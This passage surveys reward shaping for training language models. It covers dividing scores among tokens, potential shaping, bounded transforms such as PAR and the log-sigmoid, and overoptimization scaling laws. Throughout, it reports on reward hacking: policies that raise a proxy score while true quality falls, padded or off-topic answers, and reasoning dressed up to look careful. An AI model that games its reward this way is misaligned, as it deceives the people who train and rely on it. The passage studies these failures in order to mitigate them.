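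Even an accurate label does not show how the network computes a feature. SARM picked the correct answer to 63.9% of the mathematics problems in RewardBench 2, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. If the wrong answers contain calculations too, SARM's feature for calculations cannot explain this score, and something in the network that the label does not describe must help to distinguish right calculations from wrong ones.

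## Experiments that alter the learned reward before training

A developer can change the reward that a language model receives without retraining the reward model. Researchers use the name "reward shaping" for two different ways of doing this. The first divides an answer's score among its tokens and keeps the total the same, which can speed up training without changing which policy is best. The second, score transformation, changes the total by applying a function such as a cap or a sigmoid. This can change which policy is best, and developers usually want it to because they distrust the highest scores.

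### Dividing a score among tokens

In ordinary RLHF, the last token of an answer gets the whole score, and the earlier tokens get only their share of the KL penalty. The training algorithm therefore has to estimate from many answers which tokens contributed to the score.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens of an answer. The weights, taken from the model's last layer, determine how much it draws on each token when it produces the score. The method rescales them to add up to 1 and gives each token that share of the score. If an answer scores 2 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. Attention weights are never negative, so a clumsy phrase in a good answer still receives a positive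 reward.

In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) instead ran the reward model on each unfinished answer and gave each token the change in score it caused. If the score is 0.1 for the prompt alone and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 after the first, second and third tokens, the tokens earn 0.6, -0.1 and 0.2. In the paper's illustration, the answer to whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse opens with "Yes", which earns more than any other token.

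A token's effect can also depend on what comes later. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. This method credits each piece of text with the average change in score from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to piece A alone, -0.5 to piece B alone, 2 to both together and 0 to no text. A adds 1 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its credit is 1.75. B adds -0.5 or 1, so its credit is 0.25. The number of combinations doubles with each extra piece, so for longer answers *SCAR* grouped tokens into phrases or sentences and used an approximation.

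### When the best policy stays the same

Li and colleagues use potential shaping in the strict sense. An unfinished answer's potential is its current score, and a finished answer's potential is zero, as the shaping theorem requires. In the example, the token rewards add up to 0.7 instead of 0.8. The 0.1 difference is the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

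Chan and colleagues also present their method as potential shaping, but the potential in their proof depends on the future. It equals the share of the final score handed out so far, which nobody can calculate from an unfinished answer because the same opening may lead to a good or bad ending. The theorem applies only if the potential has one value for each state. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) states this condition as a potential that stays fixed and depends only on the current state.

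Dividing the score this way still leaves the best policy unchanged. Without discounting, the best policy depends only on the total reward for each answer, and the shares always add up to the original score. Shapley values also add up to the original score. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* that the best policy is unchanged for a class of methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions from its parts. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) divides the reward for a conversation among its turns in this way. The potential it uses is zero before the first turn and after the last, so the total reward for each conversation does not change.

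This argument would fail with a discount factor below 1, because moving reward from the last token to an earlier one would then increase the return. It also applies only to the best policy. Real training stops well short of that policy, and how the score is divided among tokens can affect where it stops.

### What token rewards do in practice

Chan and colleagues ran experiments similar to those of Cao and colleagues. In both, a model wrote positive film reviews, summarized Reddit posts or answered users' questions. The table shows the average score from the reward model, which Chan and colleagues averaged over training and Cao and colleagues measured on test prompts after training. "Weighted shares" means attention weights in the first three rows and Shapley values in the last three.

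| Study and task | Whole score on the last token | Equal shares | Weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Weighted shares did best every time. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, equal shares gave most of the benefit of attention weights, even though they contain no information about which tokens matter. But in Cao and colleagues' version of that task, with the same kind of 7-billion-parameter policy, equal shares did worse than leaving the whole score on the last token.

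Spreading the reward across tokens helped most clearly with long answers. When Chan and colleagues required the film reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, many training runs with a single final reward became unstable. Runs with any kind of token reward stayed stable, including those that divided the reward equally among tokens. The researchers did not search extensively for settings that might have stabilized the single-reward runs.

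Attention weights did badly when Li and colleagues tested them on question answering. LLaMA-7B reached an average score of 1.46 after ordinary training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It reached only -0.43 with attention weights, and 3.48 when each token was rewarded for its change in score. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

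| Starting model | Score, ordinary PPO | Score, token rewards | GPT-4 margin, ordinary PPO | GPT-4 margin, token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

With LLaMA, the answers improved along with the score, but with the two newer models, token rewards raised the score and barely changed GPT-4's evaluation of the answers.

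Finer division can also add noise. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, note that people usually judge whole sentences, for instance whether a claim is correct, and that a single token often has no quality of its own. Their method divides the score among sentences first and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. In tests with Gemma-2-9B and aggressive training settings, early training was more likely to become unstable when the score was divided among tokens alone than when it was divided among sentences. Token detail still helped later on. GPT-4o-mini preferred the combined method in 54.5% of comparisons and the sentence-only version in 35.4%. In practice, the method rescales the training update for each token and clips the result, so the argument from unchanged totals does not strictly apply.

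Token rewards make a policy better at raising the score it is given, so it may also exploit errors in that score sooner, if there are any. Chan and colleagues raise this risk. They saw no extra reward hacking in their experiments but did not examine the question fully.

### How a curve changes the best policy

Score transformation deals with errors in the score itself. Suppose policy A always writes answers that score 1, while policy B writes answers that score 5 half the time and -2 the other half. B might write in a way that suits some prompts very well and others badly. A sigmoid, the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, maps every score to a value between 0 and 1.

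| | Average raw score | Average after capping at 2 | Average after a sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Policy B: 5 or -2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 |

B has the higher average under the raw score, but A does with the cap or the sigmoid. The sigmoid preserves the ranking of individual answers, but it changes which average is higher because it shrinks the gap between 1 and 5 far more than the gap between -2 and 1. This would not matter if a policy could choose the best answer to every prompt separately, with no KL penalty. In practice there is a KL penalty and the same network has to answer every prompt, so training constantly trades a gain on one answer against a loss on another.

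Normalising the reward by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation is harmless by comparison. It changes only the offset and scale, which amounts to choosing a different penalty weight.

### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Favouring A makes sense only if B's score of 5 is worth less than it appears. One reason to suspect this is that a learned score is the true reward plus an error, so an answer can score highly by being excellent or by having a large error in its favour. Selecting the highest scores therefore also selects for large errors. People's comparisons do little to correct these errors, because most comparisons involve ordinary answers.

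Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy pursues such a score too far. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its choices. As a policy trained on a proxy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score followed the curve

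change in gold score = d × (α - β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and amount of training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d is about 7.4, although the proxy score rises throughout.

Larger policies gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve its gold score there, so in that experiment the penalty worked much like stopping early.

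Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new law relating performance to optimization and the amount of preference data, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

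The harm that very high scores can do depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they rise. Suppose one in 100 million of the starting model's answers scores 10,000 or more because of an error. A new policy writes such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, though its answers are no better on average. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01, so the KL penalty is small.

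This is possible because the error has a heavy tail, so very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. If the chance of exceeding a score t were exp(-t), the same change would need a KL divergence of about 10, nearly a thousand times as much. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results in 2024. When they measured several open reward models, the tails looked light, so heavy tails could cause reward hacking but are not an established explanation for the cases seen so far. A bounded reward removes the danger in either case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing one answer in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.001.

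Rewards computed by a program can also be unreliable at the top of their range. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to every correct answer, even if the model's reasoning was unsound. Yuan and colleagues documented such cases in 2025 and proposed rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for the whole solution. A rubric can separate answers that the simpler check gives the same maximum score, whereas a cap on the reward leaves the answers that reach it tied.

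### The log-sigmoid and the reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curve from a definition of success. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is the sigmoid of the score's lead over the reference. They want training to multiply the starting probability of each answer by its probability of being good. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies it by exp(reward), so the reward has to be the logarithm of that probability:

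new reward = ln sigmoid(score - reference score)

Wang and colleagues consider two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference in quality that a person would hardly notice. Training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the new reward multiplies it by 1.01.

The reference is essential because it cancels the undetermined offset for each prompt. Without it, an offset of 10, which is harmless with raw scores, would push all the answers to that prompt onto the flat part of a curve. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as the reference. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

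Logarithms also help when a developer wants answers to be good in two respects. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. If the two judgments are independent, the first answer has an 81% chance of being both helpful and harmless, and the second has a 45% chance, so adding the logarithms of the probabilities favours the first.

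The experiments trained a small PaLM 2 model using reward models with 220 million parameters. At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed reward produced more winning answers than training on the raw score. It also produced fewer lists and fewer answers with advice to consult a professional, both of which the raw score had encouraged. Because the models were compared at equal distance, the curve cannot have helped only by holding the policy back. One of the two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, may share some of the smaller models' errors, but judging with PaLM 2 led to the same result. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, and applying the curve without a reference made results worse.

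### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared many such methods and proposed two design principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses a plain sigmoid:

PAR reward = average of sigmoid(score - score of a reference answer)

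The average is over several reference answers that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. If the new answer scores 3 and the reference answers score 2, 1 and 4, the sigmoids of the differences are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.27, and the reward is their average, 0.63. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of how often a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer.

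The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid treat bad answers very differently:

| Lead over the reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | -4.02 | 0.02 |
| -2 | -2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | -0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | -0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | -0.02 | 0.98 |

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid both level off at the top, but only the sigmoid also levels off at the bottom. Improving a very bad answer from -4 to -2 adds 1.89 points under the log-sigmoid and 0.10 under the sigmoid. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training begins because the policy's first answers are much like the references.

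Fu and colleagues expect a bounded reward to help because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return. Very large rewards make the return harder to predict, and the critic's errors then lead to overly large changes in the policy. The critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR. Their two theorems add less support than the experiments do. One bounds the variance of the return by 1 / (1 - γ)², but this bound is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and infinite without discounting. The other proves that the sigmoid has the lowest variance among rewards whose average for every answer equals the sigmoid's value. This shows that adding noise to the sigmoid increases variance, but it does not compare the sigmoid with any other curve.

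### Seven alternatives on one small model

The main experiments trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores and seven alternatives:

- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- ODIN trains a separate output to absorb the effect of length.
- Reg penalises large scores while the reward model is being trained.
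- Mean-std subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation.
- Clip cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the running mean.
- Min-max rescales scores to lie between the running minimum and maximum.
- LSC is the log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues.

The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on a set of test prompts called AlpacaEval 2.0. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared each answer with one from the starting model. The last column uses the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set during training.

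| Method | After one full pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Mean-std | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clip | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of the pass, training on raw scores had ruined the model. In one such failure from the other dataset, a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compared. The model praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices.

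PAR scored highest at the end of training, but every method reached about the same peak during training, so PAR's advantage is that a developer does not need to stop at the right moment. The abstract gives its lead on this benchmark as 5 points or more, but the lead over min-max in the table is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction. PAR also scored slightly higher at the end than at its "best" checkpoint, so differences of a point or two mean little.

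When the researchers doubled the length of training, the win rates for WARM and min-max declined, but PAR's stayed high. They still write that reward hacking is "ultimately unavoidable" if training goes on long enough. One reference answer per prompt worked as well as ten, but a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

In these experiments, this reward model's estimate of how often an answer would beat the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points. Above that, the actual win rate fell as the estimate rose.

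The evidence for each design principle is less clear. Lower caps on the score reduced hacking, as expected from the first principle, but so did raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. Compressing scores into a range of 1 increases the relative weight of any given penalty, which may explain part of PAR's success and most of min-max's, since min-max only rescales the scores. For the second principle, a curve that rose slowly and then levelled off abruptly did worse at first and led to hacking later. Curves with a reference also did better than curves without one, but a reference both removes the offset for each prompt and places the start of training on the steepest part of the curve.

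### Other models and algorithms

The comparison with seven alternatives used one small model, and its win rates came from an AI judge. The latest version of the paper adds a human check of 200 examples and tests PAR against raw scores on three more models and under other training algorithms.

PAR's benefit varied widely across models and training algorithms. With PPO on Llama 3.1 8B, raw scores led to hacking and then collapse, while PAR trained steadily. With A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, on Gemma2-9B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 50% to zero, and PAR avoided the collapse. On Qwen3-4B, PAR made little difference with PPO and finished slightly behind raw scores with GRPO, at about 81% versus 84%.

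GRPO has no critic. It standardises scores within each group, so a function applied to the reward can affect training only through its curvature. GRPO was more stable than A2C on both Gemma models. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, GRPO with raw scores raised the proxy score while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. The same happened to a lesser degree with PAR, which ended near 62%. DPO, which trains directly on comparisons without a reward model, reached about 74%.

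A curve such as a sigmoid cannot correct the order in which a reward model ranks two answers. If the model scores the padded version of an answer higher, that version still earns more after the sigmoid, though the policy gains less by padding. Removing that advantage requires changing the score itself, as the corrections for length and hedging do. Levelling off also weakens the training signal where the reward model is right. Answers that lead the reference by 4 and 6 points earn 0.982 and 0.998 under PAR, so rewards for very good answers barely vary and the policy can learn little from the difference.

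## Whether shaping conflicts with a simple, faithful objective

By design, a sigmoid such as PAR changes which policy is best. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so in principle a reward can guide a learner at every step and still represent the goal faithfully. This may not hold in practice, because the environment may change, the learner may have limits that the theory doesn't include, and the goal itself may be too complicated to write down.

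### What exact shaping preserves

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the theorem of Ng and colleagues on potential shaping holds for any starting states and any transition dynamics. If the environment doesn't change, even the advantage function that Knox and colleagues studied preserves the best policies when used as a reward, so the most helpful reward possible is also faithful.

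The guarantee for new environments has two conditions. One is that the learner must use the same discount factor as the shaping formula. Suppose a potential rises by 20 points when the agent steps out of a cell and falls by 20 when it steps back. Without discounting, the two changes cancel. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the fall as only 18 points, so the loop now gives it a net gain of 2 points.

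The other condition is that the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches, not just on the action that usually leads there.

### Swapping the controls

Suppose a reward model for the five-cell corridor takes only the agent's button press as input. It learns from people who reward progress, and ends up giving 0 for pressing right and -2 for pressing left. Someone then swaps the controls, so that pressing right moves the agent left. An agent trained on the learned reward presses right at every step, so it stays against the wall in cell 1 with the maximum score of 0. The true reward is still -1 per step until the agent reaches cell 5, so an agent trained on it learns to press left.

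The reward shaped by distance also works after the swap if it is computed from the cells before and after the step. The table shows the rewards for a press in cell 2.

| Reward | Right, original controls | Left, original controls | Right, swapped | Left, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Shaped, computed from the cells | 0 | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| Shaped, stored by button | 0 | -2 | 0 | -2 |

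The two shaped rewards are identical until the swap. The third reward fails because it is based on an effect the button no longer has.

A shaped reward that keeps the right goal can still steer the agent the wrong way if the environment changes. Suppose a wall blocks the way from cell 3 to cell 4, and a new passage opens from cell 1 to cell 4. Under the old potential, the steps from cell 1 to cell 3 still carry no penalty, which draws the agent into a dead end. Every complete walk from cell 1 to the goal still earns exactly 4 points more than under the true reward, so the best route is the same under both, but the agent may take longer to find it.

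### Separating the goal from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the general argument that shaped rewards may fail when actions start to have different effects. Their method, AIRL, learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent trains to make its own steps look like the expert's. The classifier gives each step the score

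f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') - h(s)

It then estimates the probability that the step came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability the agent's policy gives the action. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so h can represent guidance toward the goal while g represents the goal itself.

Fu and colleagues proved that a perfect fit separates g from h, up to constants, if each action in a given state always has the same outcome and the true reward depends only on the current state. In the corridor, g would be -1 in cells 1 to 4 and 0 at the goal, and h would be roughly the value of each cell. The unknown constant in g doesn't change which behavior is best in the endless, discounted tasks that the proof assumes, but in the corridor, where episodes end, it could make avoiding the goal better than reaching it.

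The proof also requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. The corridor meets this requirement only because of its wall. From cell 1, the agent can either stay there or move to cell 2, which links the odd cells to the even ones. Without that link, a learned g could add a bonus in the odd cells and a matching penalty in the even ones, and no one could detect this from the demonstrations.

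Fu and colleagues also state that a reward must depend only on the current state to work however actions move the agent. This claim is too strong, because the shaped reward computed from the cells also depends on the next cell, and by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however the buttons work.

AIRL was tested in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage function. After a change to where the actions led, the state-only reward still gave the best policy, but the action-dependent reward gave one barely better than random.

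In a larger test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run forward with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and averaged 130.3 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5. A policy that had imitated the original expert scored -58.8 on the damaged robot without retraining. When AIRL's reward could depend on actions, the robot failed to move forward. In a maze whose wall moved from one side to the other, the state-only reward was the only one that consistently led the agent to the goal.

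Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the task stays the same. On the original HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. This may be because the true reward in HalfCheetah penalizes large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express. On the other three tasks in that comparison, the drop was much smaller.

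### Training a new agent on a finished reward

Gleave and colleagues later used the same kind of maze and got worse results for AIRL. They trained new policies on each learned reward, first in the original maze and then with the wall moved. The table gives the average true return over nine runs. The first column of results is for the policy AIRL trained while learning the reward.

| Reward | Original policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
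|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | -5.19 | -6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward values | | -5.47 | -6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | | -5.57 | -5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | -5.43 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | -5.05 | -30.7 | -29.0 |

The AIRL rewards failed even in the maze where they were learned, so the moved wall cannot be the cause. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policy took, but not for those a new policy takes early in training. A restriction that in theory separates the goal from shaping does not help if the learned reward fits poorly.

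The reward fitted to comparisons transferred well, but this is weak evidence about shaping, because a program made the comparisons using the true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* reports that rewards learned in this maze contain little shaping, and warns that other learned rewards may contain a lot. None of these studies tested whether a reward learned from people who favour progress would still work after a wall was moved.

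McKinney and colleagues made retraining their main test. In their view, if a reward can train only the agent that learned alongside it, the method has really learned a policy and used the reward as a training aid. For HalfCheetah, they ran reward learning ten times at each of several practice budgets, using 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips each time. They then froze each reward and trained five new agents on it, for a total of 50 per budget.

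The budget set how much the original agent practised, from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the same number of comparisons each time. This is the experiment where more practice led to worse new agents. The clips covered the range from bad to good more evenly with the smallest budget than with the largest.

The effect does not always occur. In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward in one corner, new agents did slightly better than the originals, and extra practice did not harm them. But the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards still started to grow after 400,000 steps of practice, so a learned reward can move away from the true one without visibly affecting the agents trained on it.

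The learned rewards failed because the comparisons contained too little information about the situations an untrained agent encounters. These failures are not evidence that shaping conflicts with the goal. An exactly shaped reward would easily pass a retraining test, since guidance helps untrained agents most. Nor did the rewards fail because the goal was complicated, since the true reward in HalfCheetah is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort.

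### When outcomes depend on chance

Chance makes it harder to learn a reward that transfers. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and reaching either is worth 1. A learned reward of 5 for A and -3 for B has the same average, so every policy has the same expected return under the learned reward as under the true one. If the action later leads to B every time, its learned reward falls to -3, while its true reward is still 1.

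Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of error has no limit. Any number can be assigned to each action in each state, and some reward will match the true one on average in the old environment. In the new environment, that same reward will average exactly the assigned number for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, even slightly.

The theorem applies when the data depend only on the average consequences of actions, as an expert's policy does. It does not apply to noisy comparisons between clips if people judge by partial return, because their choices then reveal the reward for A and for B separately. If people judge by regret, the theorem does apply, because their choices depend on advantages, which average over what might have happened. Judging by regret puts the most guidance into a learned reward, but in a stochastic environment it also leaves more undetermined about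 how that reward will transfer.

### Rewards designed for limited agents

The argument so far assumes that the learner can find the best policy for whatever reward it gets. Real learners often can't, and a designer may then get better results from a reward that differs from their own objective. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) approaches this through evolution. Animals pursue things such as food and warmth rather than pursuing reproductive success directly, and evolution favours the animals whose pursuits lead to the most offspring.

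The search for such a reward is called the optimal reward problem:

best reward = the R for which an agent guided by R scores highest on the designer's objective

The designer's objective is one of the candidates for R, so the best reward can never do worse than the objective. According to Sorg, Singh and Lewis in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, the best reward can do better when the agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals.

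Shaping alone can make up for some of an agent's limits. An agent that looks only one step ahead in the corridor sees a reward of -1 in both directions, so it has no reason to choose either. If the reward is shaped by distance to the goal, the agent walks straight there.

Other limits call for a reward with a different best policy. Imagine a delivery robot that loses 1 point per step and 20 more if it falls. It can take four steps along a ledge or six steps around it. Its planning software assumes that the robot never slips, but it falls on one in five trips along the ledge. The designer can leave the reward as it is or subtract an extra point for each of the three steps beside the ledge.

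| Reward given to the robot | Planned score, ledge | Planned score, detour | Route taken | Actual average score on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's objective | -4 | -6 | Ledge | -8 |
| Objective plus ledge penalty | -7 | -6 | Detour | -6 |

The altered reward describes the goal less faithfully, but the robot does better on the goal when it follows the altered reward. Potential shaping could not have produced this improvement, because it would have changed the planned scores of both routes by the same amount. However, the penalty helps only a clumsy robot. A robot that never slips would score -4 on the ledge, but the penalty makes it take the detour too.

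### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces, because otherwise it may learn to take pieces and lose. Barto also helped formulate the optimal reward problem, which is compatible with this advice. The advice preserves the meaning of the objective, and the optimal reward problem still measures success by that objective while giving the agent a second function to follow. The difficulty is that the second function depends on the agent.

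*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines this difficulty in rewards that experts tune by hand. A reward that matches a task's true measure of success is often sparse, so experts usually replace it with a dense one, which they adjust by trial and error. The resulting reward can overfit to the learning algorithm used during tuning and work less well with another. The researchers found evidence of this overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions.

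The experts also tended to rate each action in each state in isolation, although the algorithm maximizes total reward. Ratings that look sensible one step at a time can then add up to a positive total around a loop, which rewards the agent for repeating it. These ratings are closer to advantages than to rewards. Experts who write a reward and raters who compare clips may therefore both be giving advantages in place of rewards, which is safe only if the numbers are consistent with each other.

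Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, considered the designer's limits instead of the agent's. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. They let people write a separate reward for each environment and then inferred a common objective, assuming that

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces)

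Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A written reward is therefore evidence about the objective only through the behaviour it produces in the environment it was written for.

Ratner and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and with a robot arm. Compared with tuning one reward for all the environments, designing a separate reward for each took 51.4% less time on average, and the inferred objective led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. The 30 participants in the grid-world study saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so the study did not test how well people can express their own wishes.

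### How a small error can permit a large loss

A learned reward always contains some error, and a small average error does not guarantee a good policy. The limit that Gleave and colleagues proved on the damage is

lost return ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 - γ)

K measures how well the sample of steps used to compute the distance covers the steps the agents will take. If a policy takes some step ten times as often as the sample contains it, K must be at least 10. If the sample leaves out a step that the policy takes, no value of K is large enough, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

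Even with full coverage, the guarantee is weak. In an environment with five states and two actions, such as the corridor, K can be as high as 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 when steps are sampled uniformly from all conceivable ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of size 1, the limit on the loss is 8,000 times the distance. A distance of 0.06, about the best that the comparison-based reward achieved in the maze, would allow a loss of 480 points, while the worst possible loss in the corridor is about 6.6. The theorem shows that the loss approaches zero as the distance does, but it does not explain why rewards with ordinary errors often work.

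The more practical lesson is about coverage. A reward that is accurate on ordinary behaviour can still permit a very bad policy if a learner finds the place where it is wrong. The reward with a false goal looked almost identical to the true reward on an expert's steps, but policies trained on it failed again with the wall moved, where they returned -29.1.

A large distance does not prove that a reward is harmful either. If an environment moves the agent at random regardless of the agent's actions, all policies have the same expected return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no loss. Therefore, no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment.

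Watching a trained agent can also fail to reveal a difference between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a three-by-three grid, one of which included a cliff with a penalty of 4. The distance between the rewards is 0.27, but agents trained on them would behave identically as long as moves never fail. In that case, the best policy for both is to walk along the middle row. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for the reward with the cliff is to walk along the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1.

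### Whether a simple reward is the right target

Michaud and colleagues argue that objectives are often simpler than the policies that achieve them. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to become much more complicated as agents become more capable, while human objectives stay about as complicated as they are now. The advantage of examining the reward rather than the policy should therefore grow.

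They expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand, which is the reason for learning them. A reward could therefore be simpler than a policy and still be far too large for anyone to read.

Their argument also applies more to a goal than to a shaped reward. A reward of 1 for winning at chess fits on one line, but a table listing the advantage of every legal move would fully specify perfect play. The closer a learned reward comes to the advantage, the more of the policy's complexity it takes on. Someone who finds such a reward hard to read can't tell from that alone whether the goal is complicated or only the shaping is.

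A reward can be too simple to be faithful. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 for bringing a parcel to the right address and 0 otherwise. This describes the job well on most days, but if the road to the address is closed, taking the parcel back to the depot and dumping it in a river both score 0. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

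Simplicity therefore helps with checking a reward, but it is not evidence that the reward is right. Michaud and colleagues found a rule in their small grid that rewarded the agent when no goal block was visible, and this rule was as simple as the true one. A more sensible target is a reward as complicated as the wishes it has to express, with any guidance for the learner kept separate.

### What each added term can cost

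*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that every shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. Sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer ways to score, and they leave room for solutions that no designer would have thought to reward. Dense rewards can keep the steps of an argument on track, but they take more expertise to specify. A model may also learn to make its reasoning look careful, for instance by adding transition words, without reasoning any better.

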